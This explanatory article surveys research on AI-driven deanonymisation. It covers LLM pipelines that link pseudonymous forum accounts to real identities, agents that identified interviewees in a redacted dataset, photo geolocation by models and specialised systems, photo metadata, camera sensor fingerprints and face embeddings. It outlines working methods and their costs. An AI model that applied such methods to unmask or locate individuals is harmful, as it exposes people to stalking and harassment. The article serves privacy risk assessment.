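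The attack worked because Netflix and IMDb both stored a title, a star rating and a date, so a program could compare the two column by column. A forum post that says "we walked out halfway through, on our anniversary" also implies a rating and a date, but the algorithm could not extract them. A person would have had to read the post, decide which facts mattered and repeat this for every candidate.

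General-purpose models can now carry out the original attack. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents plain-language instructions, a pool of 1,000 Netflix records and two deliberately blurred ratings for each target. GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% and 56.0% for the two settings of the 2008 algorithm designed for the task. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3% and varied a lot between runs. With eight ratings, the models and the algorithm all scored above 97%. The agents could write and run code, so they may have partly rebuilt the algorithm, and the pool was about 1/480 the size of the original.

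### From tables to free text

Lermen and colleagues kept the logic of the Netflix attack and replaced the table with models that read. Their pipeline has four stages.

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted, discards remarks that reveal nothing, and writes a short profile of what the person has stated or implied about their work, home, tastes and circumstances.
2. **Search.** A model turns each profile into an embedding, and the system retrieves the candidates closest to the target. "Ward sister at the infirmary" can land near "nurse in Leeds" although the phrases have no important word in common.
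3. **Reason.** A model compares the target with a shortlist of 15 to 100 candidates and picks one or none. In two of the three experiments, a more capable model then checked the pick.
4. **Calibrate.** The system attaches a confidence score to each proposed match and drops those below a chosen threshold.

One experiment replaced the confidence score with a tournament. A small model compared proposed matches two at a time and picked the more plausible one, and after 15 rounds the system had ranked the matches from most to least plausible. This method needs many proposed matches to compare, so it suits someone unmasking accounts in bulk but is no use to a stalker with one target.

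### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues tested their web agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. A model summarised each person's posts and removed their name, usernames, personal websites and code repositories, but left in employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues.

The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) from these summaries. It named the wrong person for 25, which made its precision 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

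Two smaller tests on Reddit went less well. Among 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, the agent, which did not see the usernames, got 13 right and 5 wrong. It named only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a software careers forum, with one mistake. Without direct identifiers, many of the career posts were generic talk about software engineering that thousands of people could have written. Each correct name in that group cost $4 to $16.

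### Matching within a fixed pool

The largest test of the pipeline ran in the opposite direction, starting with a known person and looking for their hidden account, as an employer or an abusive former partner might. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
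|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embeddings are useful for producing a shortlist of candidate matches, but they are a poor way to determine whether the top candidate is right. At 99% precision, almost all of the recall depends on a model that can compare two profiles and detect, for instance, that the dates of a job don't fit.

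The 45.1% figure is sensitive to a few errors. It represents about 445 correct answers, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, so a couple of confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way. When the researchers varied the size of the pool, the result for the full 89,000 accounts at 99% precision was 33.0%.

The 0.1% result comes from running the Netflix method on a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, which a language model had extracted from the Hacker News posts. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people but could not distinguish these correct matches from its incorrect ones. The experiment therefore compares current models with an 18-year-old algorithm that was not designed for this kind of data. It did not include a matcher trained on pairs of professional profiles and forum accounts, which would be a stronger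 baseline.

The second test used data closer to what the Netflix method was designed for. The researchers collected 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, such as those for horror and for Letterboxd, a film-diary site. They treated each user's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts, and reduced both to film reviews with no other personal details. The new method's recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. The Netflix method found nobody at 99% precision.

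Those low averages conceal a steep rise with the number of films that a person had discussed in both places:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Nearly half the users had only one film in common between their two accounts, and for them film opinions were a weak clue. The average excludes people with no film in common, so it would be even lower if it covered everyone who posts in both places.

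The third test split each person's Reddit comments into an earlier and a later half and removed a year between them, so that the halves could not be matched on the same news story or house move. The system looked for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. The right account was among the 15 nearest for about 80% of them, so the reasoning step could match no more than that. With the tournament, the system still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. All the users had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, over three years or more. Someone who opens an account to ask a single question about their marriage gives a matcher far less information.

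### Interviews and chat logs

In all of these tests, the researchers already knew who the subjects were. A dataset that Anthropic released in December 2025 allowed a test on people whose names had been withheld. It contains 1,250 partly redacted interviews about using AI at work, all conducted by an AI interviewer, including 125 with scientists.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work in their interviews. An agent then searched for the publications, with each search costing less than $0.50 and taking about four minutes. The agent was very confident about seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand. A paper with five authors still leaves five possible interviewees, but some of the six publications were theses, which have only one author.

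Lermen and colleagues ran their web agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people. The researchers rejected two names that the transcripts contradicted and judged the other nine correct. Ko and colleagues also found six scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six that Li found. None of these counts was checked against a list of the scientists' real names. A match on method, timeline and team is probably right, but the researchers checked only the names that the agents proposed, and the results do not show which people the agents missed.

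Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

The share of people identified depends heavily on who is counted. Lermen and colleagues identified nine scientists, which is 27% of the 33 they tried and 7% of all 125. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with ordinary workers who had no publications to find, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the direct attempts, so a stronger one might have found more.

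Everyday chatbot conversations seem to contain fewer usable clues. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations that a model had selected as relevant to privacy, with names and email addresses masked. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could be certain it was right because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. An agent did better with the search histories that AOL published in 2006, identifying 10 people from 40 histories. But the researchers had chosen those 40 from about 1.6 million because the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept coming up in them.

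To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li also generated artificial interviews with 822 real people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model turned facts from those pages into an interview about AI at work, leaving out the person's name. Agents then tried to identify the person, with the original Reddit forum excluded from their search results. The best five of 15 configurations identified the person 47% to 48% of the time. Two of the five used models with openly available weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone with the hardware can run without a provider monitoring their use.

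The hardest step for the agents was finding the right page. When the person appeared in the search results, the agents named them in 91% of cases. Three of the open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, presumably from training data, much as models recognise familiar authors from a single text.

### Larger pools and rarer matches

A pool of 89,000 accounts is small beside a platform with millions. Lermen and colleagues therefore measured recall on pools from 10 accounts up to the full 89,000 and found that it fell by a roughly constant amount each time the pool grew tenfold. For the LinkedIn test at 90% precision, their fitted line is

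recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates. A million candidates gives 98.35 − 8.88 × 6, or about 45%, and 100 million gives about 27%. The same method applied to the Reddit histories split in time gives about 35% for a million.

The line fits the measured LinkedIn points to within about three and a half percentage points, and a million is only one tenfold step beyond them, so 45% is a reasonable guess for a forum resembling Hacker News. The estimate for 100 million is much less reliable because it extends the line by three such steps. The Reddit estimate rests on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000, and the researchers ask readers to allow for large margins of error. Matching accounts in real pools could be harder or easier than the line suggests. A larger pool contains more similar accounts, which can push the right one off a shortlist of fixed length.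 But the Hacker News candidates were already alike because most were interested in technology, and a million accounts from the general public would include many that a model could easily rule out.

The pipeline's cost also grows with the pool, because a model has to read every candidate's posts. The $1 to $4 per person applies to the web agent. At an assumed cent per account, running the pipeline on a million accounts would cost $10,000. A jealous ex-husband probably couldn't afford that, but a data broker easily could, and after paying once it could search for as many people as it likes.

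All these estimates assume that the person sought is in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also calculated that if only one target in 10,000 has a match in the pool, recall would be about 9% at 90% precision. They concluded that the attack would still work in difficult real-world conditions.

The data cannot support that conclusion when so few searches have a match. If 10,000 of 100 million searches have a match, a recall of 9% means 900 correct names. For 90% of the answers to be right, the system can return at most 100 wrong names from the other searches, or about one per million. The test included roughly 5,000 profiles without a match, so the lowest nonzero error rate it could measure was one in 5,000. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the system named nobody for any of those profiles.

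Making no mistakes in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 3 in 5,000 (the usual 95% limit when no errors occur). At that rate, the 100 million searches would return 60,000 wrong names alongside the 900 right ones, and precision would be about 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that precision is at least 90% would take about three million error-free attempts. The researchers warn that results for very rare matches vary widely, and they calculated this one without the tournament.

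### Whether practical obscurity still holds online

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". Their experiments better support a narrower claim that one of them, Daniel Paleka, made in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. He said that anyone whose safety depends on nobody ever spending hours or days investigating them now has a broken security model.

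A reader of the researchers' summary of the work objected that none of the people studied had been trying to stay anonymous. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn have no reason to be vague about their employer. When a test splits one person's history in two, that person wasn't trying to keep the halves separate, whereas someone with a secret account may avoid the topics they discuss on their main one.

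Later work suggests this could have inflated recall a good deal. Wen and Li's agents identified 48% of people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, while their search of the real interviews yielded 3.4%, though the weaker model accounts for some of that gap. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found a similar contrast with a simpler method. They used embeddings to match anonymous chatbot conversations to earlier ones by known users, and included outsiders who were not among those users. They set the threshold so that 10% of outsiders were wrongly matched at least once. In a group of only about 30 coding-agent users, the method then correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of them. For general chatbot users, the figure was at most about 10%. If outsiders were as common as known users, at least half the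 general users flagged would be false alarms.

Lermen and colleagues reply that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary profiles. This depends on the attacker being calibrated well enough to decline to answer when it has little evidence.

The reliability of a model's reported confidence depends on the model and the setting. In Wen and Li's tests, six configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they reported high or very high confidence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its confidence was "very high" and only 44% when it was "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its "very high" answers with web search and 55% without it. A searcher who applies one model's confidence threshold to another could accuse many innocent people. Every subject in those tests also had a public page to find, so the tests don't measure how often a model names someone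 when there is no correct match.

If the true success rate for ordinary people is the 3.4% from the interviews, and an attempt costs $4, a search is worthwhile only if the name is worth at least about $118 to the searcher. Most people wouldn't pay that much to unmask a stranger who was rude online, so obscurity still gives the average commenter some protection. With a human investigator who charged $400 and succeeded equally rarely, the threshold would be nearly $12,000, so the protection is about a hundredth of what it was. For someone who posts often about an identifiable career, the threshold is already down to a few dollars.

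Few people can go years without revealing a true detail about themselves, and their old posts remain available to better models. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) suggested that little has changed for people who already had to hide from determined investigators. That seems right only for someone, such as a careful dissident, who has never revealed such a detail.

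Once a searcher has a name, compiling a profile of the person is also cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this from public sources, starting with minimal details, typically a full name and an affiliation. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts were accurate. With the $1 to $4 for the web agent, an attempt to get from a pseudonymous account to a profile of its owner costs less than $7.

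## Locating a photo from its background and metadata

Someone who never shares their address may still post a breakfast photo with a street sign visible through the window. Image geolocation uses what a photo shows to work out where it was taken. It is a form of attribute inference, since the answer is a place and not a person.

### When a place identifies a person

A photo from a kitchen window can lead to one household, while one from the top of the Eiffel Tower shows only that somebody was among the millions of people who go there. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two risks. Individual risk arises when a recognisable person appears at any location. Household risk arises when a photo shows a home or the private space around it, such as a fenced back garden, even if nobody is in the picture. A selfie in the garden carries both risks. Individual risk tends to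 pass because the person moves on, but household risk lasts for as long as the family lives there.

A more precise guess also leaves fewer candidates. Luo and colleagues count a guess as precise if it falls within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true location, a distance they take from California's privacy law. A circle of that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre. In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, it leaves about 3,000 candidates, whereas a guess within 100 m leaves about 94. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, the larger circle contains about 30 nurses and the smaller one about one.

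A photo of a public place can also lead to a person's home if they keep going back to that place. In 2019 a stalker traced the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through a railway station reflected in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues imitated the case by photographing reflections in car bodies and glass.

Photos that are harmless individually can together reveal where someone lives. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes an agent called Argus that worked through the posts of an invented user. One photo showed the name of a housing development, but several cities had a development of that name, so Argus did not choose between them. A later photo contained a district name in small print and a notice about property-management fees. The district name identified the city, and the notice suggested that the user lived there rather than just visiting.

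### How specialised systems find a place

Some specialised systems divide the Earth into cells and learn to predict which cell a photo comes from. Designers usually make the cells smaller where they have more training photos, because the system needs examples from each cell. One such classifier, released with a collection of about five million street-level photos called OpenStreetView-5M, uses 11,399 cells. If these were all the same size and covered only land, each would be a little smaller than Northern Ireland.

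Retrieval systems store an embedding of every reference photo together with its coordinates. Given a new photo, they find the most similar stored one and copy its location. This can be accurate to a few metres if somebody has already photographed the same spot, but it fails badly otherwise. *Pinpoint* (2026) presents a system that searches both ordinary internet photos and street views, then reranks the candidates. It needs no language model to produce an answer, but its operator must first compute and store embeddings for the whole reference collection. A related system, GeoCLIP, embeds photos and map coordinates in the same space, so it can compare a photo directly with points on the map.

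PLONK generates coordinates by starting from a random point on the globe and moving that point in small steps towards places that fit the photo. It learned which way to move from its training photos. Repeating the process from other starting points gives a spread of plausible places, which is useful for a photo of a beach that could be in Portugal or Chile.

### Reasoning from signs, plants and buildings

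A general-purpose model can locate a photo without a reference collection. The user uploads the photo and asks where it was taken, and the model combines visible details with what it learned in training. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro located one street scene. Two phrases on signs suggested Indonesia or Malaysia. The model then used the place name "Gambir", a railway company's logo and a distant monument to narrow the location to the area near Gambir station in Jakarta.

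Much of this resembles GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street view and mark its location on a map. For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 written explanations from three of the game's best players, including the 2025 world champion. The players most often cited roadside infrastructure, followed by vegetation and architecture. For example, a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap points to Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

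In Zhang and Cheng's test, Gemini mentioned building style for 97% of the photos, but its errors were smallest when it cited stations, bus stops or airports, and next smallest when it cited written text. It placed 49% of the photos within 1 km, so its median error was just over 1 km, but its mean error was 141 km. Another third of the guesses were between 1 and 25 km out, in roughly the right city but the wrong neighbourhood. These figures suggest a less stark split than Zhang and Cheng's conclusion that the models either find decisive evidence or go badly wrong, with little in between.

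A searcher cannot rely on the model's explanation to tell a good guess from a bad one. Talreja and colleagues scored models' explanations by how well they agreed with an expert's. Experts' explanations averaged 57 out of 100 when compared with each other, and those of the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Two small open models scored 22 and 24, little better than the 18 scored by a language model that was given the location but not the photo. Models tended to name a country first and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the photo.

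### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

On the usual benchmarks, specialised systems still appeared to be ahead of general-purpose models. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this lead came from recognising who took a photo. One person's photos tend to be taken with the same camera, framed in similar ways and concentrated in a few regions. If a system's reference data contain other photos by the same person, it can match those traits and copy the location without recognising the place.

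Jiang and colleagues audited five benchmarks and measured the share of test photos whose photographer also appears in the reference data. It was 98% for OpenStreetView-5M, 75% and 70% for two collections from the photo site Flickr (YFCC4k and YFCC26k), and 56% for MP16-Reason-Test. Im2GPS3k had no overlap, but it is a poor substitute for the others because only 198 people took its 2,997 photos.

The researchers then divided the street-level photos again so that no photographer's photos were in both the training and the test data. This shrank the training data by 18%, which might have lowered accuracy by itself, so they also made an equally small control set by deleting photos at random. On about 127,000 test photos, PLONK named the right country for 72.7% when trained on the full data, 73.2% with the control set and 46.6% with the photographers separated. Having less data made almost no difference,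 so separating the photographers caused the drop.

For a wider comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 5,000 of the street-level photos and 10 methods on the 4,536 photos in YFCC4k. The general-purpose models ran zero-shot without the reference data, so their scores stayed the same.

| Method | Street level, right country: usual data | Street level: photographers separated | Flickr, within 1 km: usual data | Flickr: photographers removed |
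|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 66.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 57.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| GeoRanker (retrieval and reranking) | 70.8% | 47.8% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| PLONK (generated coordinates) | 73.6% | 46.9% | – | – |
| Copying the most similar photo | 70.7% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 8.3% |
| G3 (retrieval and a language model) | 56.6% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 9.1% |
| Cell classifier | 60.4% | 20.2% | – | – |

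Gemini moved from fourth place to first on the street-level photos and from third to first on Flickr. The control matters more for the Flickr figures because the usual database contained 467 of the test photos. Jiang and colleagues deleted those from the control database as well, which cut GeoRanker's accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%. Removing the test photographers' other photos lowered it to 12.1%, which accounts for about 13 of the roughly 20 percentage points GeoRanker lost. Most of the rest probably came from the database no longer containing the test photos' locations.

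PLONK lost 25 points even on test photos from cells that kept some training photos, so the drop probably doesn't come only from deleting places that no other photographer had covered. When the researchers left the Flickr database intact, GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6 points on photos whose photographer was in the database but trailed it by 9 on the others.

A system that copied the location of the most similar street-level photo selected one by the same photographer 58% of the time, compared with the 32% expected if only distance mattered. Even among matches between 200 and 1,000 km from the right place, where the two photos could not show the same scene, 45% were by the same photographer, compared with an expected 10%.

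The comparison has a weakness that favours the general-purpose models. Jiang and colleagues could remove the test photographers' pictures from PLONK's training data but not from Gemini's, which may include many public Flickr photos. They checked for memorised coordinates and found that Gemini's guess was within 10 m of the true location for 0.55% of the Flickr photos, compared with 14.35% for G3 when its database still contained some of the test photos. Gemini is therefore unlikely to have memorised locations on a large scale, but it may still have learned from other photos by the same people.

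Text in the pictures also helped Gemini. Of the 5,000 street-level photos, 274 had their coordinates visibly printed on the image. Gemini placed 348 photos within 1 km, but if it read all the printed coordinates correctly, it placed only 74 of the other 4,726 (1.6%) that accurately. After the same correction, it would still lead in naming countries, at about 64%.

The result supports the conclusion that a good general-purpose model is now more likely than the specialised systems in this test to locate a picture by a photographer who has no other photos in the reference data. Recognising the photographer, which Jiang and colleagues removed as a factor, can still cause harm. If someone with hundreds of public, geotagged holiday photos posts one picture from an anonymous account, matching it to the old photos could link the accounts and expose that person.

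### Photos like the ones people post

Street views and Flickr albums differ considerably from the photos on an ordinary phone. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 general-purpose models on four image collections, including one chosen to resemble social media posts. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of the photos in that collection within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km.

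About 85% of the photos in the social media collection contain text, which probably explains much of the difference, because text such as the name over a café's door makes a place easy to find. The 61% is also less exact than it looks. Every model's score on this collection is a whole percentage, which suggests the researchers used about 100 of its 1,000 photos. If so, the true figure could be anywhere between about 51% and 71% from sampling error alone.

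Luo and colleagues tested photos closer to those that matter most for privacy. They took 500 pictures on iPhones in six regions of California, including staged selfies and scenes around private homes, some with visible house numbers or licence plates. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7% of the pictures to within 564 m, and GPT-5 located 17.4%. The 268 lay people recruited online located 6.0%, even though they could search the web.

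The models did worse as the scenes became more private. Their average accuracy was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes without people than for selfies in public, and another 3 points lower for selfies at home. Accuracy for reflections was lower still, at 3.5%. All the photos came from one state, so the results may not apply to places that appear less often in the models' training data.

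A stalker probably has several photos of a target. If each of ten pictures from the same neighbourhood had a 19.7% chance of being located correctly, and the chances were independent, at least one guess would be right 89% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because pictures of a featureless suburb would all lack useful clues. But if several guesses landed on the same few streets, the stalker could use that agreement to judge which guesses to believe, which isn't possible with a single photo.

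Captions can help locate a photo more than a better model does. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested ten models on 1,080 Korean street scenes. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 15.9% within 1 km from the image alone and 16.6% with a caption about everyday activities. It placed 56.5% with a caption like a social media check-in, which mentioned the location or somewhere nearby. An AI model wrote the captions, so they may be more informative than what people actually post, but the results still give an idea of how much a mention of the location can help.

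Search tools have improved accuracy only modestly. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent around OpenAI's o3 model that could crop a photo to its informative parts, run reverse image searches and read the pages it found. They tested it on 1,000 Flickr photos graded by difficulty. On the 349 "difficult" photos, the agent named the right country for 40.1% and the right city for 11.7%, compared with 35.5% and 9.7% for o3 alone.

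The share of difficult photos without an answer fell much further, from 45.8% to 22.6%. That amounts to about 81 more answers but only 16 more correct countries, so most of the additional answers were wrong. On photos of moderate difficulty, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone, partly because image searches returned unrelated places that looked similar. A reverse image search might also have found a test photo's Flickr page, and a newly taken photo has no such page.

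### Streets, addresses and human experts

Identifying the city where a photo was taken is much less precise than identifying the address. The table shows how close the best model in each test came to the true location.

| Photos | Best model | Within 1 km | Within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 61% | – |
| Panoramas from large cities (Zhang and Cheng) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | – |
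| Flickr (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 7.5% |
| Everyday and private scenes in California (Luo and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% (within 564 m) | – |
| Korean street scenes (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 3.5% |
| Street level, worldwide (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0% | 0.4% (no printed coordinates) |

The rows differ in both photos and models, so they cannot be used to rank the models. They do show that results can vary severalfold with the kind of photo. All of the 100 m figures are below 8%, so finding a house from one arbitrary photo is still unusual.

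The specialised systems don't seem to fill this gap. On the new benchmark in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), four specialised or fine-tuned models placed between 1.0% and 2.6% of photos within 500 m of where they were taken. *Learning to Wander* (2026) reports that retrieval models such as GeoCLIP name countries reasonably well but are weak on cities and streets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at both levels.

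The most recent comparison with expert players comes from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*. They let 23 models turn, zoom and walk around in stored street views, including 42 rounds from the finals of GeoGuessr's world championships. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with an average of 4,352 points out of 5,000. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Mao and colleagues calculate points from the error *d*, in kilometres, with a formula that approximates the game's own:

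points = 5,000 × exp(−*d* / 1,492)

A guess 207 km off therefore scores 4,352 points, and one 70 km off scores 4,770. A guess 1 km off still scores 4,997, so finding the right village scores almost as high as finding the right house.

The finalists had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. But the finalists could place their guesses on a map, and counting only the better of two guesses raised their score. When the researchers stopped the models from walking, Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646, which suggests that exploring had hurt it more than it helped. It still trailed the finalists by 124 points, about the standard error in its main run. Mao and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so the best current models may already have closed the gap.

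They also asked the models to name places instead of giving coordinates. The five strongest named the right country 81% to 89% of the time but the right street only 27% to 45% of the time, or three to five correct answers out of 11. Web search improved the championship scores of 7 of the 13 models that used it, partly because some of them gave up less often.

Experts also keep a small lead at naming countries. In the test by Talreja and colleagues, the three players were right 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 91.2% of the time. The players could use quirks of Google's camera cars, which don't appear in private photos. The models easily beat people without much training. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports that leading models did better than six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of the game, although the volunteers' average errors ranged from 1,720 to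 3,751 km. This second comparison matters more for practical obscurity, because a jealous ex-partner probably can't ask an expert player for help.

New models are not always better at locating photos. In August 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its own holiday photos, and GIJN published the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. For a photo of a Dutch beach hotel beside a Ferris wheel, most earlier models had identified the right country, but two versions of GPT-5 chose France. Only Google's AI Mode named the town. The longer trend is still upwards. In 2025, the best model that Grainge and colleagues tested placed 11.6% of a sample from OpenStreetView-5M within 100 km. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 15.7% of another sample within 25 km.

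### What the file itself records

A photo file can also record where the photo was taken. Phones and cameras add a block of data called EXIF, which can include coordinates, the date and time, the device's make and model, and sometimes its serial number. Photographers and editing programs can add the creator's name, a description and a copyright notice.

Reading these fields takes no judgement. EXIF stores latitude and longitude in degrees, minutes and seconds, and a parser (a small program that extracts fields from a file) converts them:

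decimal degrees = degrees + minutes/60 + seconds/3,600

A latitude of 51° 30′ 36″ is 51.51 in decimal degrees. One hundredth of a second of latitude is about 30 cm on the ground, so any significant error comes from the phone's positioning or from someone altering the metadata field. In December 2012, coordinates left in a published photo revealed the location of John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, without any use of AI. He was hiding from the Belizean police at the time.

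A general-purpose model cannot improve on an exact value in a photo's metadata, but it can combine the fields with other clues, and the user doesn't need to know that EXIF exists. Given 200 photos from someone's online shop, an agent could run a parser, find that the evening pictures cluster at one address and the weekday ones at another, and check both against what the seller has written about their job. Metadata may also include a photo's location, date and photographer, which can fill in what models are worst at guessing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a test in which models did better on a photo's location than on its date, and better on its date than on the photographer.

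Whether a stranger can read a photo's metadata depends on how the photo was shared. ITPro Today's *How Facebook Handles Image EXIF Data* reports that Facebook strips EXIF data on upload. However, in 2019 tests described in *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*, by IPTC, the standards body behind the main format for captions and credits, Facebook kept a few fields for claiming rights and removed the other EXIF fields. Other platforms vary, and in *Photo Metadata Research* IPTC treats removal as a fault because it separates photographers from their credit. Photos sent by email or shared through a cloud drive keep all their metadata, according to Kaspersky's *Do your online photos respect your privacy?* Because these tests are old, the safest check is to upload a photo, download it again and inspect its metadata.

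Stripping the public copy also doesn't stop the platform from keeping the original data for itself.

### Sensor fingerprints and content credentials

Removing the metadata leaves another trace of the camera in the picture itself. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in quite the same way, because of tiny differences in manufacture. For each pixel, roughly,

recorded value = light × (1 + *k*) + random noise

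where *k* is a small deviation that stays the same from photo to photo. An examiner filters out the visible scene from several photos by one camera and averages what is left. The random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of photos, so 50 photos reduce it about sevenfold, while the pattern of *k* values remains. This pattern is the sensor fingerprint. If it correlates strongly with the residue of another photo, the same camera probably took both.

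The method performs verification or linkage. It can connect an anonymous account to a public one whose owner used the same phone, but it cannot name a phone's owner if the examiner has no other photos from that phone. Heavy compression, cropping and the processing inside modern phones all make the method harder to use.

A general-purpose model is poorly suited to detecting such a pattern directly, because systems often shrink a large photo before the model processes it. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the fingerprint. An agent that can run code could still apply the standard method to the original files, so the user would not have to learn it.

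Content credentials are a deliberate record of where a file came from. The camera or editing program attaches a list of statements, such as the device used and the changes made, and signs it cryptographically. The signature covers a hash of the image, a short code calculated from its contents, so later tampering can be detected. Verification software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate. A model can't do this by looking at the picture, so it would need to call the software.

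A valid credential shows who signed the statements and that the signed content has not changed since. The signer is often a manufacturer or software company, and the credential does not have to name the photographer. If it does, a credential that a journalist adds to prove a photo is genuine can expose a source who took it, unless somebody removes the name before publication.

### Keeping metadata out of a test

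A model that can read the coordinates in a photo's file could score well on a geolocation test without using the image. Researchers testing geolocation should therefore copy only the pixels into a new file with a neutral name, since a name like "leeds_kitchen.jpg" also hints at the location. Grainge and colleagues removed all explicit metadata, and Wang and colleagues removed the EXIF data. Luo and colleagues kept the coordinates in their files as a record of the right answers, so anyone who reuses their collection has to remove them before testing a model.

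Removing location metadata from test photos is not enough if the image itself displays the location. The 274 street-level photos with printed coordinates would have passed any metadata check. Mao and colleagues hid the address box and road labels that Street View normally displays, and ran their main tests offline so that models could not look up information. A test that uses photos from public websites should also block access to the pages where the photos first appeared, and the account used for the test should not pass its own location to the model.

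Putting false coordinates in a photo's file tests whether a model relies on the location metadata. Zhang and colleagues did this while testing defences. o3 named the right country for 50% of photos before the change and 52% after, and the right city for 27% both times, so it was evidently not relying on the metadata. Researchers should repeat the check for every agent they test, because an agent that can run code may be able to open the original file even when the model behind it receives only pixels.

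## Recognising faces

People can crop a street sign out of a photo before posting it, but cropping the face out of a portrait defeats its purpose. A person's face is also the same everywhere and changes slowly, so one photo published with their name can be used for years to identify them in photos that don't name them.

Identifying people by their faces can mean naming a famous person from memory, comparing two unfamiliar faces to see whether they match, or searching a gallery of stored faces. Of these tasks, gallery search is the one that exposes people who aren't well known.

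### How a face becomes a list of numbers

A specialised system first finds the face in a photo. It then locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate and crop the photo so that the face is in a standard position. The crop is often only 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns it into a list of numbers, typically 512, called an embedding. Developers train the network on labelled photos of many people so that photos of the same person produce similar embeddings.

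The system compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) measured it for celebrity photos using ArcFace, a well-known face-recognition network. Two photos of the same person averaged 0.49 and photos of different people averaged 0.08, so an operator would set the threshold between the two. Searching a million stored faces takes about half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

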